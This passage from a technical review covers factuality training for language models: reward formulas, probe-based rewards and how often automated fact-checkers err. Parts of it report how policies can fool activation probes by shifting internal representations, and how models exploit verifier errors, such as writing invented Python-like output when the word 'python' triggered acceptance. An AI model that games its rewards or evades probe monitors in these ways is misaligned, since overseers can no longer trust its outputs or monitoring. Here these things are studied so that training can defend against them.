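For biographies, using questions about claims gave much better results than using names, but it made little or no difference for medical answers. Word matching beat GPT-3.5 in all four comparisons, which is surprising because word matching cannot tell when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. An error that affects every answer equally does not change their ranking. They say word matching underestimates the model's uncertainty. Missing paraphrases would be expected to make it overestimate uncertainty instead, but the argument holds in either case.

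None of these versions can catch an error that the model makes consistently. After confidence-based training, Llama-1 wrote that Greta Gerwig's film *Lady Bird* came out in 2012, five years too early. We can't tell from one biography whether the model would give that date every time, but if it did, the claim would receive the highest score.

### Training a model to assess its own claims

Sampling 20 answers per claim is slow for live reinforcement learning. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sampling with a model that judges each claim in one pass. The method, developed at Baidu and called KLCF, is also meant to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. The goal is an answer that uses as much of what the base model learned in pre-training as possible and adds nothing beyond it.

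Most of the work happens before training. The base model, a version of Qwen2.5, answers about 13,000 prompts, and a smaller model extracts the claims from its answers. Qwen2.5-72B compares each claim with ten Wikipedia passages and labels it supported, refuted or undecided. A model then removes duplicates and trivia from the supported claims for each prompt, and the remaining claims form a checklist. With the 14-billion-parameter base model, the average prompt had 38 supported claims and 11 checklist items. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a self-assessor, a copy of the base model that estimates the probability that a claim is true without seeing any evidence.

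During training with GRPO, one model compares the policy's answer with the checklist, and the self-assessor judges every claim in the answer. If the answer agrees with a items, contradicts b and omits m, the factual part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{fact}}=\frac14\cdot\frac{a}{a+b+m}+\frac14\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}+\frac12\,\bar p ,$$

where p̄ is the average probability from the self-assessor. For example, an answer that agrees with six of 11 items, contradicts one and omits four, with an average probability of 0.8, earns about 0.75. Smaller terms for length, format and general quality complete the reward.

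Li and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with each part separately and with both together. In the table, recall on LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The last column gives the share of comparisons on Factory, a set of difficult prompts, in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

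| Factual reward | FActScore, biographies | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Preferred on Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 0.678 | 81.5% |
| Self-assessment only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 0.369 | 15.3% |
| Both, weighted as above | 61.2% | 55.2% | 0.681 | 65.5% |

Self-assessment alone made the answers far more precise, but they contained much less information and GPT-4.1 rarely preferred them. Adding the checklist restored the detail but removed more than half of the precision gain on LongWiki. In a separate comparison that started from a fine-tuned model, a reward based on FActScore gave higher LongWiki precision than KLCF (64.7% against 59.7%) but much lower recall (0.472 against 0.663). The FActScore reward had no term for coverage, so this comparison does not show whether documents or self-assessment give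 better verdicts. The same Qwen2.5-72B that labelled the training claims also judged the claims in all these tests, so the policy may have scored higher by learning that model's mistakes.

Li and colleagues call the reward free of external knowledge, which is true only during reinforcement learning, since both the checklist and the self-assessor's training labels come from Wikipedia. But training on those labels seems to have added little to what the base model could already do. On 3,000 claims, half of them true, the 14-billion-parameter base model judged 81.0% correctly with a few examples in the prompt, compared with 83.5% for the trained self-assessor.

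The self-assessor also trained on none of the claims that Wikipedia left undecided. For the same base model, there were about 115,000 of these, compared with about 26,000 that Wikipedia refuted. The self-assessor has therefore learned to recognise statements that contradict an encyclopedia, but has had no direct training on invented details that no encyclopedia mentions, such as the chess set in Michael Collins's office.

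Scoring an answer this way took 2.0 seconds with many requests in parallel, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore when all three used models of similar size. These times exclude the preparation, which requires fact-checking hundreds of thousands of claims once.

KLCF can only teach the policy to use facts the base model can already produce, because a fact gets onto the checklist only if it has appeared in the base model's output at least once. That can still leave many facts to recover. Asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B gave her birthday as April 18, 1978, and her law school as Columbia. After KLCF training, it gave the correct date, February 3, and the correct school, New York University. Li and colleagues chose this example, so it may not be typical.

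### Reading doubt from activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, may carry information about truth that never appears in its answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used this information as a reward to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They extracted it with probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input.

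The probes learned from documents too. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out nearly five million checkable spans, such as dates, names and citations, and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65.5% of the spans and judged 22.9% unsupported. The rest had too little evidence or received conflicting verdicts.

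One probe finds the checkable spans in a new answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false. If the estimate reaches 0.7, the policy receives the span in a separate prompt. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so. In an answer about the court case Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States, for example, the policy began to describe a raid on a logging operation, then wrote that there had been no such raid and that the government had seized company records.

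The policy writes 32 continuations for each doubtful span, and these form a group much as in GRPO. Two further probes score the continuations. One estimates whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one, and the other estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim. Both take as input the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text.

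The frozen Gemma also checks that each continuation is readable and specific. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so their reward is capped at 0.65 and falls further when the policy retracts too often. After 60 training steps, the policy successfully retracted about half of the errors the probes caught and corrected fewer than 3%. Corrections were much more common by the end of training, after 360 steps.

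Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in hallucinations in answers that each contain roughly 60 checkable claims.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Not counting errors that the insertions resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

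Only the first 10 points come from a model that answers without assistance. The rest requires running the probes whenever the model is used and choosing the best of 32 continuations for each doubtful span. Inserted corrections contribute most by improving the text that follows, perhaps because the model stops building on its errors or writes more carefully. Much of that effect needs no training. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the paper, inserting the original Gemma's own corrections reduced errors by 24.9% through this effect. Including the errors that the corrections fixed directly, the total reduction was about 31%.

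In the full system, the probes caught 56% of the false claims. The policy corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Retractions outnumbered corrections, which suggests that a model can often detect an error without knowing the right answer. A retracted claim stays in the text, followed by its withdrawal.

The system also damages some true claims. The probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of these claims, but the trained policy maintained almost none, probably because the reward rules give points only for corrections and retractions. The 13 points for direct fixes already account for this damage. In about 3% of answers, an inserted correction or retraction disrupted the rest of the text. Later in the Silverthorne answer, the policy wrote that it knew of no such case, then alternated between discussing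 the case and retracting what it had written.

Side effects on the unassisted policy were small. It made as many checkable claims as before, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original policy's in 50.9% of comparisons. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by one point or less, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Over the first 300 training steps, scoring all continuations with the probes cost about $3,800, while the search fees for Gemini alone would have been about $344,000, roughly 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the labels for the probes, which required two rounds of claim checking and the grading of about 660,000 sample continuations. At the same price of $35 per thousand requests, that work would cost nearly $60,000. The saving on a first run would then be closer to sixfold, and it would grow with every further run that used the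 same probes.

Having Gemma grade the text itself would take even fewer resources than using probes, but it works less well. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 continuations for each doubtful span, then picked the best using either the probes or Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. Picking with the probes properly handled about 34% of the caught errors, compared with 22% for the grades. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written grades made more false claims than it had before training. Gemma's activations evidently contain information that it does not use when grading.

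Goodfire suggests several possible reasons why the model's knowledge of which claims are false goes unused. The model may not be confident that the task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Post-training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts of the network that detect a false claim may have little influence on the parts that produce text.

### Whether a probe survives training

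Optimising against a probe can make it unreliable, since the policy may change its activations instead of its behaviour. If s is the probe's score for an answer y to a prompt x, the gradient that raises the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}\big[s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s\big].$$

The first part makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second changes the activations so that the same answer gets a higher score, which doesn't help the reader. The second part disappears when the probe reads a frozen copy, because training the policy cannot change the copy's activations.

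This precaution seems to have worked for Prasad and colleagues. After training, they used the reward probes to choose among the policy's continuations. The chosen continuations handled about 55% of the caught errors properly, whether the probes used activations from the frozen Gemma or from the policy itself. The probe that detects false claims, applied to each model's own activations, caught 62% of them in the original Gemma's answers and 61% in the trained policy's.

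In a follow-up from Goodfire, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the danger more directly, though not on factuality. They used probes to discourage unwanted behaviour such as flattering users, reward hacking and harmful output. In the reward-hacking experiment, letting the gradient flow through the probe's score stopped the hacking but badly degraded the original probe, although a new probe fitted to the trained model could still detect the behaviour. When no gradient flowed through the score, the original probe remained largely reliable.

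Fel and colleagues identify three reasons a probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to a different direction in the activations, disappear from the layer the probe reads, or persist in a form too complex for a simple probe. Refitting the probe solves only the first problem, which is the one they mostly observed.

Refitting the probe repeatedly during training could produce models whose activations no simple probe can read, according to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. The harmfulness experiment by Fel and colleagues also supports keeping the probe fixed. Rewards from a frozen copy led to less harmful output than rewards from continuously updated probes, at the same level of usefulness, and left the trained model easier to monitor.

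The policy can still exploit a frozen probe in one way, by writing text that the probe wrongly scores as a good correction. Gemini's grades suggest that this was not the main effect in the factuality experiment. Using web search, Gemini judged that the policy properly handled 17% of caught errors at the start of training and 52% at the end, without any selection among continuations. But the probes had learned to imitate Gemini's grades, so a mistake that Gemini reliably overlooks could raise both the reward and the measured success.

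## How often the automated checker is wrong

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for the automatic version of FActScore, but this figure applies to a model's average score, not to single claims. They had each model write biographies of 183 people, then compared the checker's estimate of the model's precision with the precision that human fact-checkers found. If the checker wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, the mistakes cancel out and the reported error is zero. But training depends on the verdicts on individual claims, because it uses the reward to distinguish one answer from another.

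Min and colleagues also measured how well each verifier found unsupported claims. Their F1 score combines the share of a verifier's rejections that were correct with the share of unsupported claims it rejected. The table shows both measures for ChatGPT's biographies, whose precision the human fact-checkers put at 58.3%.

| Verifier | Estimated precision | Distance from human figure | F1 on unsupported claims |
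|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B with retrieved passages | 75.4% | 17.1 points | 61.9% |
| The same, plus the hidden-word test | 58.7% | 0.4 points | 70.5% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 65.1% | 6.8 points | 80.2% |
| Coin flip | 50.0% | 8.3 points | 45.0% |

Llama with the hidden-word test came closest to the human average, but ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately. Most of ChatGPT's errors were wrong acceptances, which raised its average, while Llama's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. A coin flip came closer to the human average than Llama with passages alone. The 2% figure also depends on choosing a suitable verifier for each model, since Llama with the hidden-word test underestimated PerplexityAI's precision by 9.9 points.

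Human fact-checkers disagree too. Two freelancers labelled the same claims for a tenth of the biographies, and they agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. About a fifth of the disagreements came from plain mistakes, but most concerned debatable claims, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. He is called one in the title of his Wikipedia page, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented his.

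Wei and colleagues used these human labels to test SAFE. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE and the human annotators gave the same verdict 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If all the shared verdicts were correct, SAFE would be right on about 93% of claims (72 + 0.76 × 28). This estimate is generous because nobody re-examined the shared verdicts. The comparison also favours SAFE because the annotators could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web.

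*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly reports that, on pairs of long factual answers, AI judges with search tools agreed with the reference labels more often than human annotators did. Without tools, GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 63% to 78%, depending only on the prompt and how a program read its reply.

### An audit of 300 claims

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an audit of VeriScore. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from an untrained model and 50 from each of five versions trained for factuality. Two thirds of the claims came from biographies and the rest from answers to other factual requests. The sample contained similar numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, and at most one claim from any answer. The two researchers saw each claim in context with up to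 ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They counted a claim as unsupported if the results did not settle it.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%, but the consensus covers only the 203 claims on which the annotators agreed. That leaves out many of the hard ones, so the 84% does not show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person. VeriScore matched 80% of one annotator's labels and 75% of the other's, about as often as the annotators matched each other.

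The errors were very uneven. On the consensus claims, the annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Suppose that VeriScore accepts 60 of the 100 claims in a set of answers. The expected number of true claims is then

$$0.97\times 60+0.35\times 40\approx 72 .$$

The hallucination rate would be about 28% instead of the measured 40%. This correction assumes that the consensus claims are typical of all claims, including those on which the annotators disagreed, and that the two rates hold outside a sample chosen to balance the labels. It also treats support in the search results as truth, which probably makes the 28% too high, because a true claim that the results did not mention still counted as unsupported.

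The audit found the same imbalance in the labels of a language model that judged whether claims were relevant to the prompt. The annotators confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels and 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors occur when the checker extracts claims, before it searches for evidence. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 audited items were not claims. For example, VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported. Variation between runs can obscure small improvements. In a separate test with SAFE, two evaluations of one model on 64 prompts differed by 1.5 points on a score that combines precision and detail. That difference is more than half of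 the 2.7 points that the released FactAlign model gained in a more careful comparison.

The choice of evidence matters much more. Amatya and colleagues used the same verifier to check the same biography claims against web search results and against the subject's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision was 35.1% with web search and 14.0% with Wikipedia, and the other models that wrote long answers also scored about twenty points lower with Wikipedia. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and almost no others. Switching to Wikipedia also moved X. Chen's method from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

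Huang and Chen had found a much smaller effect in *FactAlign* (2024) when they replaced Google with a Wikipedia retriever in SAFE. The counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with the original counts at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a large drop in precision, because subtracting the same number of supported claims from every answer would leave the correlation unchanged. Their retriever could also draw on any Wikipedia article, not only the subject's own page.

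A true but obscure claim often looks false because the checker searched too narrowly. An outdated source can have a similar effect. One test by Amatya and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, which cannot support a true claim about any later event. Sources can also contradict themselves. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, so the verdict on either date depends on which passage the retriever finds.

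Shared names can produce the opposite error. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines facts about different people named Dick Hanley, one of them known for American football. FActScore checks each claim separately and finds each one true of some Dick Hanley, so the paragraph scores 100% even though no single person fits it. A checker can also reject a true claim because it found a page about someone else with the same name.

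Poor evidence can make a checker less accurate than no evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had Llama models judge climate claims from social media, with and without passages retrieved from scientific abstracts. The passages lowered accuracy, apparently because informal posts are hard to match with scientific text and the search returned misleading evidence. The wording of the claims in this dataset may also give away some of the right labels, which makes it easier to do well without evidence. Across models, replacing retrieved evidence with evidence selected by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points.

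### Claims that require expertise

Current models check simple claims well when they have the right document. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to check sentences from news summaries against the original articles. The model's labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. Two people who independently labelled 269 of these sentences agreed on 87% of them before they resolved their disagreements.

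Research reports are much harder to check, since the evidence for one sentence may be spread across several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from AI-written reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE was 55.9% accurate and VeriScore 52.5%. A checker that accepted every sentence would have done better, at about 61%, judging by the precision and recall in the paper. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported sentences, because it defaulted to "unsupported" when its search found nothing useful.

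The best checker in the study, an agent called DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These are the best results here for expert claims that a checker has to research itself, but they may be somewhat too high because the human experts who set the reference labels had revised those labels after reading verdicts and evidence from AI agents, including DeepFact-Eval.

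PhD-level specialists working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims from their own fields. After three rounds of reviewing the agents' arguments, they judged 90.9% correctly. The researchers had made most of the test claims by inserting an error into a real sentence, so the low first score partly reflects how easily an expert overlooks a plausible mistake in a long report.

DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. A training run the size of X. Chen's, with 16,000 answers of 30 claims each, would cost nearly $560,000 to check. A version that checks ten related claims together costs $0.21 per claim and scored 76.3%.

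A different weakness appears in medical answers, where a checker can miss many of the false statements. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the false statements. GPT-5.4 checked the answers against evidence that the best of four retrievers found in a collection of 30.3 million medical passages. On a subset that five clinicians had double-checked, GPT-5.4 explicitly refuted only 25.6% of the errors. Detection rose to 55.8% when the researchers also counted statements for which GPT-5.4 judged the evidence missing or conflicting, but then fewer than half of all flagged statements were real errors.

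A reward that penalises only contradictions would therefore miss about three quarters of these medical errors. GPT-5.4 found the same share of errors at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, although it used eight times as many reasoning tokens. Replacing the medical collection with Google results lowered the share to 17.4%, and the researchers found false content even on the website of UCLA Health, a hospital system. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, found 16.3% of the errors, twice as many as the general model it is based on but fewer than GPT-5.4.

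Matching the evidence to the claim is much of the difficulty. A claim may state a dose in milligrams for adults while the best passage gives milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or a general claim may rest on a study of one group. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best retriever met all five of the researchers' criteria for good evidence, such as addressing the right group of patients. Yet many passages discuss the same condition as the claim, and GPT-5.4 marked 78.3% of all claims as supported. A checker tends to reject true claims in obscure biographies because it finds too little evidence, whereas in medicine it tends to accept false claims because it finds many passages that are nearly relevant.

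A newer model can be a worse verifier. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 76.9% of the claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, while the older GPT-4o correctly judged 85.8%. On a set of everyday health claims, GPT-5 scored 50.4% and GPT-4o scored 56.0%.

### Which errors harm training

The chance of a random error depends only on whether a claim is true, so the checker is equally likely to reject any true claim. The chance of a systematic error also depends on some feature of the text, such as its subject or wording. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and concluded that whether errors are random or systematic matters more than how often they occur.

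They give a formula for the effect of random errors on a pass-or-fail reward. Applied to claims, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured precision}]=\rho^{+}+(1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,p ,$$

where p is the true precision, ρ⁺ the share of false claims that the checker accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of true claims that it rejects. In the earlier example with 100 claims, VeriScore rejected 14 of 72 true claims and accepted about two of 28 false ones. That makes ρ⁻ about 0.19 and ρ⁺ about 0.06, so the factor in front of p is 0.74. A ten-point difference in true precision shrinks to about 7.4 points on average, but the better answer still tends to score higher.

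Single comparisons are less reliable. For example, one answer might have 21 true claims out of 30 and another 24 out of 30. If VeriScore's errors were random and independent at these rates, it would score the better answer higher about 73% of the time, lower about 17% of the time, and the same otherwise. Over thousands of comparisons, correct rankings would outnumber wrong ones, so training would still move the policy toward more truthful answers.

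Experiments mostly support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics with rewards that were reversed for 40% of the questions. Its accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Random errors can also lower the final result when training is short or a KL penalty limits how far the policy can change. These tasks have a single correct answer, so models may tolerate different error rates when they learn to write long factual texts.

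Systematic errors in the verifier do not average out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimal numbers and planted errors in the verifier. When the verifier accepted every answer containing the word "python", the model began to write Python-like code with invented results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the verifier instead accepted every answer containing "Certainly", the model could add the word without changing its calculations, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, because a rare error becomes common once the model learns to trigger it.

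Systematically rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm in the same experiments. When the verifier rejected those in a certain mathematical format, the model stopped using that format and kept learning. A model that writes biographies can also avoid whatever the checker rejects, but if the checker rejects obscure facts, the model can avoid them only by leaving them out.

Suppose a policy can write ten well-documented claims about an actress and five obscure ones, and 90% of each kind are true. The checker rejects every false claim. It accepts 95% of the true well-documented claims but only 40% of the true obscure ones, because its search seldom finds them. The table compares this checker with one that makes the same number of errors on the full answer but spreads them randomly over all true claims.

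| Answer | True precision | Score with bias against obscure facts | Score with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten well-documented claims | 90% | 85.5% | 69% |
| All fifteen claims | 90% | 69% | 69% |

Random errors favor neither answer on average. The biased checker scores the shorter answer 16.5 points higher, although both are equally accurate. In DPO, the shorter answer would usually be the preferred one, and in GRPO it would usually get a positive advantage. Over many such comparisons, the policy learns to omit obscure facts that it could have stated correctly, and more training data strengthens this tendency.

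Some of this pressure is justified, because models do make more mistakes about obscure subjects. Min and colleagues found that the precision of ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. But a biased checker penalizes writing about obscure subjects more than the real difference in accuracy warrants.

Measurements taken before training may also miss errors that appear later. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more plausible. The reward does not reveal this problem, because it rises whether the policy improves or learns to exploit the checker. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the data available during training are, in general, not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers,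 so they correct the reward with separate audits of correctness. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

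## Turning claim verdicts into one reward

A checker gives a verdict on every claim, but training needs a single number for the whole answer. The formula that combines the verdicts largely determines whether the policy learns to write short, safe answers or long ones with more errors. Suppose the policy writes three answers to one prompt and the checker judges every claim correctly. Answer A has 8 supported claims out of 10, B has 3 out of 3, and C has 20 out of 30.

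### The formulas

Factual precision, S/T, puts B first and C last. X. Chen and colleagues use a smoothed version, S/(T+1), which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It is the first term of their full reward:

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu W .$$

The second term rewards detail, using the natural logarithm. In the third, W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Without this comparison, a model could do well by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The weights λ and μ make a large difference. X. Chen's main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it had no separate bonus for detail. With these weights, A would overtake B if A beat its reference answer and B did not, because they differ by only 0.023 in smoothed precision.

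F1@K instead combines precision with a recall score, min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims that counts as complete. Up to that number, the harmonic mean of the two simplifies to

$$F1@K=\frac{2S}{T+K}\qquad(S\le K).$$

The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims in a pool of model answers, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool shifted the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1. Answer C scores 0.80 with K = 20 but 0.31 with K = 100, the value in *FactAlign*. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) avoids the need for K by combining precision with coverage of a list of desired content.

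The all-or-nothing reward from T. Chen and colleagues is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction in an answer and 0 otherwise. If the documents contradict the unsupported claims in A and C, only B passes, and A and C get the same reward even though C has five times as many errors. But because this reward does not count claims, the policy cannot raise it by writing sentences that a splitter breaks into many true claims. *From Refuse to Richness* uses a stricter version that also fails an answer if any sentence lacks support. T. Chen and colleagues also tested a more lenient variant for comparison, which gives a reward of 1 when VeriScore precision reaches 0.5. All three answers would pass, so the policy would learn nothing from comparing them.

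The last formula gives one point for each true claim and subtracts c points for each false one, for a total of S − c(T − S). This total depends heavily on how the text is split into claims. For example, the true sentence about Michael Collins would earn three points with FActScore's prompt and one with VeriScore's.

| Reward | A (8 of 10) | B (3 of 3) | C (20 of 30) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
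| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | B, A, C |
| Smoothed precision | 0.727 | 0.750 | 0.645 | B, A, C |
| Smoothed precision + 0.01·log(1+S) | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.676 | B, A, C |
| Smoothed precision + 0.1·log(1+S) | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.950 | C, A, B |
| F1@20 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.80 | C, A, B |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
| Points per claim, c = 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | C, A, B |
| Points per claim, c = 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | A, B, C |
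| Points per claim, c = 3 | 2 | 3 | −10 | B, A, C |

The ranking of the answers determines what the policy learns. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, B, which has no errors, would have an advantage of 1.30 under precision and −1.23 under F1@20, so training would make it more likely with the first reward and less likely with the second.

### When another claim pays

Suppose the policy could add one more claim, which is true with probability p. Under precision, the claim raises the expected reward if

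$$\frac{S+p}{T+1}>\frac{S}{T},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{S}{T}.$$

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim's chance of being true is higher than the answer's current precision. A claim with a 75% chance of being true would improve C but not A, and no claim can improve B. The policy therefore maximises expected precision by giving only the claim most likely to be true.

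Smoothing relaxes this rule a little. The same calculation gives p > S/(T+1), so even B gains from adding a claim that is more than 75% likely to be true. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at equal precision, S/(T+1) rises with the number of claims. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with three scores 0.75 and one with fifty scores 0.98, so the incentive to add claims is strong for very short answers but almost disappears for long ones.

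The bonus for detail lowers the threshold further. With λ = 0.1, a claim needs only a 0.56 probability of being true to improve C. The logarithm makes each additional true claim worth less, but each false claim also lowers precision less in a longer answer. If the policy could keep adding claims at C's precision, its reward would rise without limit.

F1@K can reward adding a claim that is probably false. As long as S is below K, a new claim raises the expected reward if its probability of being supported, p, is greater than S/(T+K), which is half the current score. For A, even a claim that is 70% likely to be false would raise the expected reward. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall cannot rise further, so a new claim must be about as reliable as the rest of the answer to raise the expected reward.

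| Reward | Rule for p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Above S/T | 0.80 | Never pays | 0.67 |
| Smoothed precision | Above S/(T+1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Smoothed precision + 0.1·log(1+S) | Depends on S and T | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| F1@20 | Above S/(T+20) while S < 20 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Points per claim, c = 2 | Above c/(1+c) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All-or-nothing | None | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

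With points per claim, the rest of the answer makes no difference. A new claim adds p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

This explains why the order of A and C depends on c. C has 20 more claims than A, and 12 of those 20 (60%) are true. At c = 1.5 the threshold is also 60%, so the two answers tie. A developer can therefore choose c by deciding how sure the model should be before it states a claim.

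Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train with a reward of this kind. They give each claim 1 − ε points if it is true and −ε if it is false, so including a claim raises the expected reward when p > ε. Their main setting, ε = 0.6, is equivalent to c = 1.5 apart from the scale. Without the penalty (ε = 0), extra claims could never lower the reward, however unlikely they were to be true. At ε = 1, a true claim would get no points, and Liu and Wang found that the policy became too cautious. Similar scoring rules exist for short answers, where the model can abstain instead of answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the same points as Liu and Wang. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts t/(1 − t) points for an error, so answering raises the expected reward only when confidence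 is above t.

A points reward also gives full credit for true claims that do not help answer the question, which Amatya and colleagues call filler claims. Liu and Wang therefore give a flat −1 to any answer that fails a check for relevance, verifiability, format or agreement with the model's own reasoning. The size of this penalty is a little odd, because an answer that passes these checks but contains only two claims, both false, scores lower, at −1.2.

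Checker errors shift these thresholds. With the error rates estimated earlier for VeriScore (19% of true claims rejected, 6% of false ones accepted) and c = 1.5, a claim would raise the expected reward only if it were at least 72% likely to be true, instead of 60%. With c above about 4.2, even a claim certain to be true would lower the reward on average. If the checker accepted only 40% of true claims about obscure subjects, any c above 0.67 would discourage the policy from making them.

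### What keeps all-or-nothing answers from shrinking

Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding a claim never raises an answer's chance of passing. If an answer passes with probability q, and a new claim independently passes with probability p, the longer answer passes with probability qp, which cannot exceed q. An empty answer always passes. Under T. Chen's lenient rule, p is the chance that the documents do not contradict the claim, so adding an invented detail may leave the answer's chance of passing unchanged, but no added claim, true or invented, can raise it.

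The KL penalty has to preserve detail because all passing answers earn the same reward. The optimal policy makes them all more likely by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay as they were in the starting model, while failing answers almost disappear. Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 claims and half have 30, and each claim has a 2.8% chance of contradicting the documents. About 75% of the shorter answers and 43% of the longer ones pass. After ideal training, the longer answers would make up 36% of the total instead of 50%, and the average answer would shrink only modestly, from 20 claims to about 17.

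In practice, training may not reach this optimum, and the results depend on the strength of the penalty. T. Chen and colleagues found that β = 0.001 led to overly short, uninformative answers, while β = 0.003 kept them informative.

### Which words get the credit

Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If C scores above its group's average, its ten false claims become more likely along with its twenty true ones. If it scores below average, the true claims are penalised too. Over many samples, these misdirected updates tend to cancel out, because the same true claims also appear in better answers. They still add noise, so training may require more samples to distinguish the claims that caused a low score.

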